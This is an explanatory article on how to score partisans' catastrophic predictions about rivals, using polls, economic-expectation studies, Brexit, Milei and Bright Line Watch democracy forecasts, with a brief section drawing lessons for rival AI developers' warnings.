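# How accurate are partisans' catastrophic predictions about rivals, and what follows for AI

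## What is a catastrophic prediction about a rival, and how can it be scored?

A catastrophic prediction about a rival is a claim that grave and lasting harm will follow if a competitor gains power or control of a technology. Political parties make such predictions about each other at nearly every election. The companies and governments that build artificial intelligence (AI) now make them too, as do the intellectual camps that argue over its dangers. Most of the evidence on the accuracy of these predictions comes from politics, where researchers have recorded forecasts and later checked them.

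In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters on October 14–18, 2022, just before the congressional elections, roughly 80% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans said the other party's agenda was a danger that, "if not stopped, will destroy America as we know it" (The Washington Times, 2022). Among independents, 54% said this about the Republican agenda and 43% about the Democratic one. The fact-checking site Snopes (2012) noted that partisans have long predicted economic collapse, military takeover or dictatorship if the other side's candidate became president.

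Newer polls show plenty of alarm but are harder to use than NBC's, which used the same wording for both sides. In Marist Poll's *The State of the Union, February 2026* (2026), 91% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans saw a serious threat to democracy, but the question didn't specify who posed it, so two people could agree while blaming each other. *Nearly 6 in 10 Americans believe Trump is a 'potentially dangerous dictator'* (Stella, 2026) reports a poll about Trump alone.

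### Three claims in one

Someone who predicts disaster under a rival makes three claims: that the rival will win, that it will then act in a certain way, and that its actions will cause harm. Suppose a voter fears that the other party will take office, seize control of the central bank and wreck the currency. If the party loses the election, nobody learns whether the voter understood it. If it wins and leaves the bank alone, the voter misjudged the party, and if it seizes the bank but prices hardly move, the voter misjudged the economy.

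The probabilities multiply, so someone confident in each step should be much less confident in the whole prediction. A voter who is 80% sure that a rival will win, 80% sure that the rival would then act as predicted, and 80% sure that those actions would cause the predicted harm should be only 51% sure that all three will happen. Most warnings about rivals start with "if they win", so they are conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if some condition holds. This voter should be 64% sure that, if the rival wins, they will act as predicted and cause the harm.

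NBC's question has a different kind of condition, "if not stopped". If the rival takes office and the country survives, a believer can say that the courts or the opposition stopped the agenda in time, so hardly any outcome would count against the belief.

### An event, a date and a probability

Nobody can score a prediction of "the end of democracy" as it stands. In early 2026 a person could have defended or dismissed it for the United States by choosing a different measure. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), from a Swedish research group, no longer classed the country as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. Yet V-Dem still classed it as an electoral democracy with free and fair elections, as Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) pointed out. The American watchdog Freedom House lowered the country's score by three points, to 81 out of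 100, but still rated it "Free". Both organisations rely on expert judgement, according to Pew Research Center, so nobody can settle the matter by dismissing one rating as subjective.

Specialists also disagree among themselves. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 568 political scientists. In it, 55% said the United States had free and fair elections with moderate checks on those in power, while 41% chose "unfair, tilted elections and weak checks".

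To be scored, a prediction should name an event so exactly that nobody can argue later about whether it happened. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe a "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what any of the words mean. In 1988 and 1997 they had asked forecasters whether particular countries would become nuclear powers. They specified in advance that a country would count only if it officially declared that it had the weapons and backed this with a verifiable test explosion. Israel, which by their account had the bomb from 1967 but never declared it, therefore counts as a "no".

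A forecast also needs a deadline, because risk accumulates and a warning with no end date may never be proved wrong. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one war is about 4% over a four-year presidential term and about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) over a century. The forecast needs a numerical probability too, since "could" and "a serious risk" fit any outcome.

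Metaculus, a website where people record and compare forecasts, has tried to turn fears about American democracy into questions of this kind. Its *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* (2025) consists of 39 events that Bright Line Watch selected, each with a two-year window. The events include the Justice Department charging journalists under the Espionage Act and the sitting president's net worth reaching four times its earlier value. The wording of some questions still caused problems. Metaculus annulled a question about merger approvals after finding that it misstated the roles of the agencies involved and depended on nonpublic information. The site's forecasters and one AI forecasting system also read the same rules differently on whether any state had lost its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, so the forecasters put the probability at 3% and the AI system put it at 98%.

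Whoever picks the events can also bias the list. A commenter on the Metaculus announcement complained that left-wing academics had listed things they expected the Trump administration to do and called them threats to democracy. Metaculus answered that Bright Line Watch had also criticised the Biden administration harshly. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, Scott Alexander made a narrower version of the complaint. A question about bribery mentions payments into a cryptocurrency linked to the president, which so far has been a Republican form of corruption. Leaving it out would have biased the question against Democrats, but no one can prove that the question writers searched equally hard for Democratic forms. This seems a real weakness, though it shrinks with time if the list stays fixed, because questions written with the politics of 2025 in mind will match either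 party's habits less closely in 2035.

### Base rates, calibration and squared error

A prediction can meet every requirement so far and still come true whoever wins. An old election joke predicts that if a certain candidate wins, the banks will be closed and soldiers will be marching in the streets within about a week of the vote. Snopes found versions about Ronald Reagan in 1980, George W. Bush in 2004 and Barack Obama in 2008. The prediction has an event and a date, but it comes true after any election because banks close and soldiers parade on Veterans Day, November 11.

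The prediction is recognizable as a joke because its base rate, meaning how often an event of a given kind happens across comparable cases, is 100%. For real fears, the hard part is deciding which cases are comparable. In the nuclear study, the event happened within 25 years for 5 of 42 questions about possible new nuclear powers, a base rate of 12%. Tetlock and colleagues had included only countries with some plausible route to a weapon. If they had included every state in the world, the base rate would have been 1.5%, or three new declared powers out of about 200 states. Likewise, the base rate for "a new government prosecutes its predecessor" depends on whether the comparison covers American presidencies, all democracies or all states.

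To provide base rates, Metaculus checked how many of its 39 events had happened in 2021–2024. Alexander doubts that the comparison means much, because the questions were chosen in 2025 and may leave out dangers that were already familiar in favour of new ones. The earlier years would then look calm regardless of what had happened to democracy.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% chance will occur. Testing this takes many forecasts, because a single 90% forecast that fails may be the one in ten that was expected to fail. Little's *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* found that political scientists overestimated the likelihood of feared attacks on American democracy, giving them an average probability of about 45% when 22% occurred.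 Calibration alone is not enough, because someone who answers every question with the base rate will be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts won't distinguish a dangerous government from a harmless one.

Mean squared error, also called the Brier score, rewards both abilities. Each forecast gives an event a probability *f*, and the outcome *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The squared error is (*f* − *x*)², and the score is the average over all the forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25, because each forecast is off by 0.5 whether or not the event happens.

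Here are three invented forecasts by a supporter of a party that has just lost an election, about the new government's four-year term:

| Event within four years | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government prosecutes the opposition leader | 90% | Did not happen | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| The government dismisses over 10,000 civil servants | 80% | Happened | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
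| The government postpones a national election | 20% | Did not happen | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Mean | | | 0.30 |

The forecaster was on the right side of 50% for two of the three events, but her mean score was still worse than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% throughout. Her one confident false alarm, a warning of an event that does not happen, added more error than her two good forecasts could offset. If she had given the prosecution 60%, its squared error would have been 0.36 and her mean 0.15, well below 0.25. Because the penalty for a false alarm grows with confidence, a person who gives 90% to every feared event needs 70% of them to happen just to equal 0.25.

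For rare events, though, a score of 0.25 is easy to beat. With the 12% base rate of the nuclear questions, a person who answers 0% every time scores about 0.12, and one who answers 12% every time scores about 0.10. Tetlock and colleagues therefore compared their experts with both strategies. Someone who always answers 0% scores fairly well but never warns of a disaster. Squared error also penalizes a missed disaster and an equally confident false alarm by the same amount, though the two seldom do equal harm.

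### The missing comparison

A prediction of harm under a rival implies that things would go better under someone else, but only one side of that comparison ever happens. In December 2023, according to AP-NORC's *Widespread feeling that the 2024 presidential election carries serious stakes*, 87% of Democrats believed that Donald Trump would weaken democracy if elected again, and 82% of Republicans believed the same of Joe Biden. Because Biden left the race and Trump won it, no one can ever test the Republican forecast.

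The Democratic forecast has been only partly tested. Its defenders can fairly cite V-Dem's downgrade as evidence that democracy weakened, by that institute's measure, after Trump took office. But the downgrade can't show where the rating would have stood under another president. Claims about a rival's conduct are less affected by this problem, so they are easier to check than claims about the harm that follows. If a president pardons his allies, he is clearly responsible, and few people would expect his opponent to have pardoned the same men. A recession, however, might have happened under either president.

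Three research designs partly solve the problem, and the best studies combine them. One is to score many events, so that luck on any single event doesn't decide the result. This helps less than the number of events suggests, because a president who breaks one rule is more likely to break another. Little warns that the outcomes in his data are almost certainly correlated for this sort of reason.

Another approach is to test predictions about each party when it holds office. If Democrats overestimate the damage under Republicans, Republicans might just be less dangerous than Democrats think. But if Republicans also overestimate the damage under Democrats by a similar amount, the error probably lies in how people judge rivals. The parties take office in different circumstances, though, which no study can fully control for.

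The remaining safeguard is to record forecasts beforehand, because people's judgments of a period can change in hindsight. In 2017, Democrats surveyed by Bright Line Watch rated American democracy at 56 out of 100. In July 2026, Democrats looking back rated 2017 at 63. Their ratings of 2020 also rose, from 52 at the time to 60 in retrospect. People who now remember the first Trump term more favorably cannot be relied on to report how frightened they were at the time.

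Bright Line Watch has recorded a conditional forecast for each main outcome of the 2028 presidential election. Its experts expect to rate American democracy in 2032 at 49 if a Republican endorsed by Trump wins, 67 if another Republican wins, and 72 if a Democrat wins. At most one of these forecasts can be tested, and the experts themselves will give the rating used to judge it. Alexander suggests watching how the Metaculus index moves when a candidate's chances change suddenly, for instance after a bad debate. This would show what forecasters expect under each candidate without waiting for the election, but not whether they are right.

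Tetlock and colleagues asked which alternative histories were plausible. Looking back in 2022 over the previous 25 years, they found one moderately plausible change to the list of nuclear powers, an Iranian bomb. How good a forecaster looks depends partly on which history happened to occur. Rescoring the forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb widened the experts' lead over non-experts, while rescoring them as if there had been a nuclear war eliminated it.

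### From politics to AI

There are decent reasons to expect lessons from elections to apply to AI. A lab that says a competitor would build the technology recklessly makes the same three claims as a partisan, about who will win, what they will do and what will result. Like the partisan, the lab benefits if people believe the warning.

There is much less evidence for scoring predictions about AI than for scoring predictions about elections. Elections recur, and most of their consequences appear within a few years, so a record builds up. The worst outcomes that people fear from AI, such as human extinction or permanent loss of control over AI systems, have never happened. Nuclear war is the closest parallel in the forecasting research, and Tetlock and colleagues put its base rate at zero. That zero is weak evidence of safety, because some disasters would leave no one to record them.

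The scoring tools also work badly for very low probabilities. The nuclear study let forecasters answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of answers were zero. A finer scale would help record small probabilities but would help less with scoring them. As long as no catastrophe occurs, a forecast of 1% earns a squared error of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% earns 0.000001, a negligible difference even though one forecaster sees ten times as much danger as the other. The political record is therefore more useful for judging whether AI developers assess a rival's conduct accurately, which a dated question can test within months or years, than for estimating how likely that conduct is to end in an unprecedented disaster.

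## Do incomes and well-being collapse when the other party wins?

Two weeks before the 2020 American presidential election, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber asked more than 5,000 people what would happen to the economy if Donald Trump won and if Joe Biden won (*Political Polarization and Expected Economic Outcomes*, 2020). Republicans expected unemployment a year later to be 13.2% under Biden and 10.2% under Trump. Democrats expected 14.1% under Trump and 10.1% under Biden. Both groups also expected higher inflation, higher mortgage rates and slower growth in their own incomes if the other party's candidate won.

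Asking only for a single forecast would have hidden most of this disagreement. When the researchers asked about inflation without naming a winner, Republicans expected 2.0% and Democrats 2.4%. The forecasts were close because 84% of Republicans thought Trump would win and 87% of Democrats thought Biden would, so each side was mostly predicting inflation under its own candidate.

Biden won, so only the forecasts for his presidency can be checked. The table compares them with official figures for October 2021 and with the average mortgage rate at the end of that year.

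| Forecast if Biden won | Republicans | Democrats | Neither party | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation over the next year | 6.8% | 4.3% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Unemployment a year later | 13.2% | 10.1% | 10.9% | about 4.5% |
| 30-year mortgage rate, end of 2021 | 6.5% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 3.1% |

Republicans, like everyone else, were much too pessimistic about jobs. The average respondent thought unemployment already stood at 14.5%, about twice the official rate, so the change each group expected is a fairer test. Unemployment fell by about a third under Biden, while Republicans had expected it to fall by about a tenth and Democrats by 30%.

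The Republicans' predictions were more accurate on inflation. That doesn't show they were right about Biden, because prices might have surged under Trump too. GIS Reports' *Comparing the U.S. economy under Trump and Biden* attributes the surge mainly to factors that Biden inherited.

Coibion and colleagues overstate the average forecasts a little when they describe each side as expecting "calamity" under the other. Republicans still expected their own after-tax income to grow by 1.3% under Biden. With inflation at 6.8%, that would be a real loss of about 5%, though probably few respondents worked that out. Some people did hold extreme views, and for one calculation the researchers dropped anyone whose forecasts for the two candidates differed by ten percentage points or more, partly to exclude people who expected a catastrophe under the candidate they opposed.

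### Do people act on these fears?

A household that expects mass unemployment would probably put off buying a car. Coibion and colleagues thought spending might fall whichever candidate won, because the loser's supporters would become much more pessimistic, while the winner's supporters had already expected to win and so wouldn't become much more optimistic.

Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2023), in *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending*, found that people's economic expectations shifted after the 2008 and 2016 elections according to whether their party had won, but administrative records showed no effect on household spending. Chicago Booth's *Trump supporters say they're optimistic. They're not spending* describes a 2017 version of the study, which compared counties using data such as new-car registrations and credit-card spending. Trump's first victory raised his supporters'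 relative optimism eight to nine times as much as George W. Bush's victory in 2000 raised the relative optimism of Bush's supporters. Yet by June 2017, car buying had not risen in the counties that voted heavily for Trump. After Barack Obama's victory in 2008, people in areas that had opposed him said they planned to buy less, but then spent as before.

Other researchers do find an effect on spending. Sandoval and Walsh (2024), in *Sentiments and spending intentions*, used a monthly Florida survey that has recorded party affiliation since 1991. The swings in mood after elections changed people's spending plans, and after the 2016 election spending rose more in counties with a larger share of Republican voters. According to the publisher's summary, *Study suggests party affiliation affects consumer sentiment and spending intentions after elections* (2024), this was spending on durable goods.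 Cars are durable goods too, but Mian and colleagues looked for a rise in car sales and found none.

Kamdar and Ray (2024), in *Polarized Expectations, Polarized Consumption*, also find an effect, using about 60,000 households' records of scanned purchases, mostly of groceries and other everyday goods. Their main estimate is that the 2016 election raised spending in a zip code Trump won by 50 points by 5% relative to one Hillary Clinton won by 50. A simpler before-and-after calculation gives 4%, but this drops below 2% when the 2014 data are left out. After the 2020 election, Republican households cut their spending by 5% to 10% relative to Democratic ones, though the estimates are noisy and the pandemic had already pushed the two groups apart. Elections may also affect home buying. *The Political Economy of Home Buying* reports that Democrats are less likely than Republicans to buy homes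 when a Republican is president.

These studies measure different purchases in different places, so their results may all be right. At most, they suggest that an election shifts some kinds of spending by a few percent. People who truly expected ruin would presumably cut back more.

### Fear for the country, less for the household

People may be gloomy about the nation without expecting trouble themselves. Wang, Koh and Monninger (2026), in *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, tested this with American surveys covering 12 presidential elections since 1980. After Trump won in 2016 and 2024, Republicans lowered their estimates of the chance that national unemployment would rise by 7.4 and 11.2 percentage points. Democrats lowered theirs by 7.7 points after Biden won in 2020. People's estimates of their chance of losing their own job hardly changed, and Republicans' and Democrats' forecasts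 of their own dollar incomes rose and fell together.

Spending may change so little because people's expectations about their own jobs change less than their forecasts of national unemployment. Wang and colleagues simulated households whose fear of losing their own job changed as much as their national forecast, and these households' spending changed far more than real households' did. When the simulation used people's actual expectations about their own jobs, spending was close to the survey data.

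A serious weakness of the study is that its surveys rarely recorded respondents' party. The researchers inferred it from age, education, region and similar traits, and when they could check, they were right only 57% of the time. Such errors make the parties look more alike than they are. This applies to both sorts of expectation, so the errors can't easily explain why only one reverses, but they could hide a modest swing in how people see their own prospects.

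Kamdar and Ray, who use respondents' self-reported party, do find such a swing. Views of personal finances and of the national economy mostly reflect a single underlying mood, which flips when the presidency changes parties. They find that party explains about a third of the variation in this mood in recent years, whereas Wang and colleagues find that it explains no more than a tenth of the disagreement about the national economy. It seems safe to say that partisans' personal expectations move less than their national ones, but not that they stay the same.

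Some respondents may also exaggerate to show support for their side. Wang and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Bullock and others in which paying people for correct answers shrank partisan differences over economic facts. If the same applies to forecasts, some of the fear in these surveys expresses party loyalty rather than what respondents expect.

### Professional forecasters are too hopeful about their own side

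Professional economists have a reputation to protect, so they have less reason to slant their forecasts in favor of their party. In *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert (2025) looked for bias among the economists who give forecasts to the *Wall Street Journal*. In an earlier version of the study, Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023) used political donations, voter registration and partisan jobs to match 111 of the 233 people who had taken part since 1986 to a party. They identified 55 Democrats and 56 Republicans.

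When Republicans hold the presidency, Republican forecasters predict economic growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic forecasters do. According to Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?*, that is roughly 10–15% of average growth. Under Democratic presidents the two groups' forecasts are almost the same. The earlier version gives the average predictions for growth two quarters ahead:

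| | Democratic forecasters | Republican forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Under a Democratic president | 2.60% | 2.64% |
| Under a Republican president | 2.68% | 3.11% |

These economists don't seem to be gloomy about the other party. Under a Democratic president, Republicans predict no less growth than Democrats do, and Democrats don't lower their forecasts when a Republican takes office. Only the Republicans' forecasts for their own presidents stand out as higher. The 2025 version finds that Republican forecasters become more optimistic when tax cuts are prominent in public debate, which suggests that they sincerely expect tax cuts to raise growth.

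The table alone can't rule out that the Republicans were right and the Democrats too cautious. Under Republican presidents, the Republican forecasters missed by an average of 3.2 percentage points and the Democrats by 2.8, which is evidence against that explanation. But this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the gap between their forecasts. Both groups' errors are several times larger than their disagreement, and recent Republican presidencies include the 2008 financial crisis and the first year of the pandemic, when any optimistic forecast would have been wrong. The effect of party on accuracy is also statistically significant only when the researchers adjust for each forecaster's habits and each month's conditions, not in a simple comparison.

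The same economists showed no clear partisan bias in their forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates. Kay and colleagues suggest that forecasters rely more on their existing beliefs when forecasting growth because it is harder to predict. If so, bias should be worse on questions with even less data.

Ordinary voters differed from the professionals. In the 2020 survey, partisans were more pessimistic about national unemployment under the rival candidate than they were optimistic about it under their own, compared with people who leaned to neither main party. That group is a rough baseline because it includes some Greens and Libertarians. Republicans were 2.3 points more pessimistic than the baseline about unemployment under Biden and 1.4 points more optimistic about it under Trump. Democrats were 2.5 points more pessimistic about it under Trump and 0.8 points more optimistic under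 Biden. When partisans predicted their own incomes, their optimism about their own candidate was larger than their pessimism about the rival. Republicans were 0.1 points more pessimistic than the baseline about their incomes under Biden and 1.3 points more optimistic under Trump, while Democrats were 0.4 points more pessimistic under Trump and 0.8 points more optimistic under Biden.

### How much difference does a president make?

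Blinder and Watson, in an article for VoxEU, compared the 16 complete presidential terms between the Second World War and 2013. The economy grew by an average of 4.35% a year under Democrats and 2.54% under Republicans. Growth slowed every time a Republican replaced a Democrat and sped up every time the reverse happened.

A gap of 1.8 points a year is large, but it separates fast growth from moderate growth. By a common rule of thumb, two extra points of growth reduce unemployment by about one point, so the historical gap would change unemployment by roughly 0.9 points after a year. Voters in 2020 expected the choice of president to change unemployment by three or four points. Democrats' expectations matched the direction of the postwar pattern, while Republicans expected the opposite.

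Presidents probably caused only part of the gap. Blinder and Watson found that neither fiscal nor monetary policy explained it. About half came from oil shocks, productivity, growth in Europe, consumers' expectations and defence spending around the Korean War. Much of that looks like luck, although a president can influence some of it, for instance by starting a war in an oil-producing region. Their estimate leaves out factors that should have favoured Republicans, and they could not explain the other half of the gap. They found a similar but smaller gap between Canada's Liberals and Conservatives and none in Britain, France or Germany, so the American gap probably does not reflect a general difference between left-wing and right-wing governments.

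Later comparisons have the same problem. The Economic Policy Institute's *Economic Growth* also finds that the economy performed better under Democrats, but it warns that such figures can't measure what presidents cause, and notes that Obama and Biden both inherited a depressed economy. MeasuringWorth's *The Relative Performance of the Economy under the Presidents* gives separate figures for the first three years of recent presidencies, so readers can judge Trump's first term without the 9% fall in output during the pandemic.

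Consumers' expectations, which are on Blinder and Watson's list, are hard to interpret because people's fear could cause some of the harm they predict. Spending on durable goods grows much faster under Democratic presidents, and Blinder and Watson wonder whether people who expect good times cause them by buying more. But elections have small and disputed effects on spending, which suggests that expectations can't explain much.

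### Brexit, Milei and populist leaders

American presidents change economic policy only so much. Warnings about more radical changes have a more mixed record.

In May 2016, a month before Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, the UK Treasury forecast the immediate effects of a vote to leave. The government was campaigning to stay. In the milder of the Treasury's two scenarios, Britain would fall into a year-long recession, and after two years output would be 3.6% lower and unemployment 520,000 higher than if the country had voted to remain. The pound did fall sharply after the vote, but there was no recession, and two years later unemployment was lower than before the referendum. This may be partly because the Bank of England cut interest rates within weeks and the government did not formally begin leaving until March 2017.

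The Treasury's long-run forecast, published a month before the short-run one, has held up much better. The Treasury estimated that leaving with a negotiated trade agreement would make the economy about 6% smaller after 15 years than if Britain had stayed. Bloom, Bunn and colleagues estimate in *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025) that Brexit had already reduced output by 6% to 8% by 2025, with the loss building up gradually. The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, assumes a smaller long-run loss of about 4% of productivity. These estimates all depend on a guess about how Britain would have done inside the EU, but few are near zero, so a voter who concluded in 2018 that the whole warning was a false alarm would have been wrong.

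In Argentina, by contrast, much of the pain came early. In November 2023, before the presidential run-off, more than 100 economists, including Thomas Piketty, warned in an open letter that the programme of Javier Milei, a libertarian, would probably cause devastation in the short run and leave later governments less room to act. Milei won and cut public spending sharply. The official poverty rate rose from about 42% in the second half of 2023 to 53% in the first half of 2024, and the economy shrank in 2024. Poverty then fell to about 32% by the first half of 2025, below its level when he took office, and growth returned. Annual inflation fell from 211% in 2023 to 118% in 2024 and roughly 31% in 2025.

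The letter's signatories can cite the first half of 2024, and Milei's supporters can cite the recovery that followed. The letter gave no probabilities and didn't define the short run, so neither side can settle the argument by scoring its predictions. It also criticized Milei's plan to replace the peso with the dollar, but he didn't do this in his first two years, so that part of the warning wasn't tested. It is unclear whether the recovery will last. The United States had to step in to support the peso in October 2025, and some earlier promising recoveries in Argentina ended in currency crises.

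Because one country's experience could be luck, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch studied 51 populist presidents and prime ministers from 1900 to 2020 in *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023). They defined populists as leaders who built their politics on a conflict between the people and a corrupt elite. They compared each country with a combination of other countries whose economies had moved similarly before the populist took power. After 15 years, income per person was about 10% lower than in the comparison. Economies did worse under both left-wing and right-wing populists.

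Countries often elect populists when something is already going wrong, and a comparison built from past growth may not fully account for that. Still, the comparison is good evidence that some leaders leave their countries poorer for years, and that a warning about a rival can be right. It also shows that such damage is usually gradual. A loss of 10% over 15 years comes to about 0.7% a year, which a voter could easily miss. Opponents who correctly predict that a leader will do harm may therefore still be wrong to expect a crash within months.

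### Predicted misery

Voters also predict how bad they will feel. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, in *Immune Neglect* (1998), asked Texans who had just voted in the 1994 election for governor how happy they would be a month after their candidate won or lost. Supporters of the incumbent, Ann Richards, expected to be less happy if George W. Bush beat her. Bush won, and a month later they were about as happy as they had been before. The researchers attributed the error to people underestimating how readily they come to terms with bad news.

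Levine, Lench and colleagues challenged this reading in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012). They suspected that many people, when asked how happy they will be after an election, instead answer how they will feel about the result. Researchers later ask them how happy they are in general, when they may not be thinking about the election. In a study of the 2008 presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked about both kinds of feeling before and after the vote. People predicted their feelings about the result quite accurately and exaggerated only its effect on their general happiness. So a voter is probably right that she will hate the other side's victory, but probably wrong if she expects it to ruin her year.

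Some groups do suffer more than the average suggests. After the 2016 election, many Democrats told pollsters that their mental health had worsened. *President Trump Stress Disorder* (Krupenkin, Rothschild and colleagues, 2019) checked such reports against the internet searches of more than a million people. Democrats in general did not search more for depression, anxiety or treatment, which suggests that many of those reporting worse mental health were expressing opposition to Trump. Spanish-speaking Latinos did search more for these topics, and the increase lasted. Many of them had reason to fear for their own families, because Trump had campaigned on deporting immigrants.

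## How often do the feared attacks on democracy happen?

Fears about democracy have been more accurate than fears about the economy. Since 2017 Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists from Dartmouth College and other universities, has regularly surveyed colleagues across the United States about the state of American democracy. Some surveys ask for the probability of particular events, such as election violence that kills more than ten people. Little worked with the group to check the forecasts from four surveys, the last in October 2024. He left out nine events that were not clearly bad for democracy, such as Joe Biden's nomination in 2024, and four whose outcome was still unclear. The remaining 69 events had an average of 254 forecasts each.

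Overall, the average forecast was about 45%, but only 22% of the events happened. The gap was wider in the October 2024 survey, where the average forecast was 44% and 11% of the events happened.

The October 2024 forecasts probably did so badly partly because Donald Trump won. Some of the feared events, such as Trump attacking the vote count, were much more likely if he was losing. Bright Line Watch's *America Looks Ahead to a Second Trump Term* (2024) notes that the result was clear soon after midnight and that Kamala Harris quickly conceded. One election result can prevent many feared events at once, which is the kind of correlation Little warns about. He still doubts that chance explains the gap, because it is large and consistent across the surveys.

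### Partisanship or guesswork?

The forecasters are academics, and Bright Line Watch doesn't ask which party they support. Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, most of whom belong to Bright Line Watch, say in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* that the sample "likely skews Democratic", as American university faculties do. The experts' ratings of how well the country meets 30 democratic principles correlate at about 0.80 with those of Democrats among the public, and much less with those of Republicans. This may reflect a shared bias, or Democrats may have judged these matters more accurately.

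The experts were less gloomy than ordinary Democrats, however. In October 2024, Bright Line Watch asked both groups how they would expect to rate American democracy in 2027, on a scale from 0 to 100, if Trump won. The experts averaged 48 and the Democrats 32.

Some of the apparent pessimism may be guesswork. In a later survey, the experts put several events at around 50%. Bright Line Watch's *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025) points out that this answer often means a forecaster has little information. Most of the feared events are uncommon, so a person who answers 50% for "don't know" will look like an alarmist. If this were the main cause, the experts would overestimate welcome events too. Little could not check this because the surveys had asked about too few neutral or positive events. The data also don't allow a comparison of Democratic scholars' fears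 about Trump with Republican scholars' fears about Biden.

### Which warnings came true

Little grouped the experts' individual forecasts by probability and checked how often the events in each group happened. Forecasts below 10% were about right, averaging 5% when 3% of the events happened. Events given a 40–50% chance happened less than 25% of the time, and events given a chance above 90% happened only 61% of the time.

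The experts were more informative as a group. Little took the median forecast for each event, with half of the experts above it and half below. Of the 40 events with a median below 50%, only one happened, the indictment of Biden's son Hunter by the end of 2023. Of the 16 with a median above 75%, 13 happened. Since 22% of the 69 events happened, or about 15, only about one of the 13 with a median between 50% and 75% can have happened, even though most experts thought each of those was more likely than not.

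One expert may give an event 95% because of a pet theory, but most of a few hundred experts probably won't go above 75% without public evidence, such as a politician's stated plans or past conduct. Even so, three of these predictions failed. In 2020 the experts expected Trump to issue pre-emptive pardons to his lawyer Rudy Giuliani or to employees of his company. In 2024 they expected him to denounce the counting of late mail-in votes, and to encourage violence or intimidation during the voting or counting. He had less reason to do either once he was winning, so the experts may have understood him better than their score suggests.

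Little then tried two ways to improve the forecasts. He took the median of the experts' forecasts, which helps because individual errors partly cancel out. He also corrected for pessimism by replacing each forecast with the rate at which events with similar forecasts happened, which he estimated with a smooth curve. The table shows the mean squared error for each method.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected for pessimism |
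|---|---|---|
| Individual forecasts | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The typical expert's uncorrected forecasts barely beat the simple rule of giving every event 0%, which would have scored about 0.22. They did worse than giving every event 22%, which would have scored about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78). Nobody knew the 22% figure in advance, but a forecaster who had assumed that most feared events don't happen would have come close.

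The corrected median, at 0.10, comfortably beats both rules, so the experts knew which events were more likely. They erred mainly about how likely the events were overall. The 0.10 probably overstates the corrected median's accuracy a little, because Little seems to have tested the correction on the same 69 events he used to derive it.

Specialists in American politics made the best forecasts, but they still overstated the probability of bad events by almost 20 percentage points, and their error was just under 0.20. People outside political science, or in its smaller subfields, did only slightly better than they would have by answering 50% to every question. Experts who had completed ten or more surveys did better than those who had completed one or two, and the quarter of experts who rated American democracy lowest did worst.

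When 78% of the feared events don't happen, anyone who gives lower probabilities is likely to score better, whether through insight or temperament. So the less worried experts' better scores don't show that they understood the country better. In a worse period, the most worried quarter of experts might score better.

### Nine predictions about Trump's second term

Just after the election in November 2024, the experts forecast events in Trump's second term, and Little applied his correction to nine of the forecasts. This is a fairer test because none of the nine had been settled when he worked out the correction.

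| Event | Median forecast | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's administration has the Justice Department suspend a prosecution over the 2020 election or January 6 | 98% | almost unchanged |
| Trump pardons himself for any federal charges he faces | 79% | above 50% |
| The administration has the Justice Department investigate Biden or another leading Democrat | 75% | above 50% |
| Trump creates a board that can recommend removing generals | 70% | 41% |
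| The administration deports millions of undocumented immigrants | 67% | lower |
| Trump's appointees challenge a media outlet's broadcast license | 65% | lower |
| The administration fires tens of thousands of civil servants | 63% | lower |
| The Senate parliamentarian is removed by June 30, 2025 | 50% | 14% |
| Trump tries to stay in power after January 2029 | 45% | lower |

At least two of these feared attacks have happened. Trump pardoned nearly everyone charged over the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, including violent offenders, which ended the prosecutions still under way. He also told his attorney general on social media to prosecute his political enemies, according to Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026). The Justice Department later subpoenaed five Democratic leaders in Minnesota, including Governor Tim Walz, Harris's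 former running mate.

Whether the prediction about investigating Democrats came true still depends a little on its wording. A stricter version on Metaculus counts as true only if the Justice Department announces an investigation or prosecution of a current or former president or vice president, a top congressional leader, or someone who managed an earlier impeachment of the president. In August 2026 that question was still open, and forecasters gave a 45% chance that this would happen by the end of the year.

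Trump has acknowledged that he cannot run for a third term, but the prediction that he will try to stay in power can't be proven wrong until January 2029. Most of the other predictions have no deadline, and some have no clear threshold. It's unclear whether employees who resigned under pressure count as fired, or whether opening an inquiry into a broadcaster counts as challenging its license. The experts' forecast of a self-pardon was also hard to reconcile with the 90% chance they gave that the Justice Department would drop each of its two cases against Trump before he took office. The department did drop them, which left him with no federal charges to pardon himself for.

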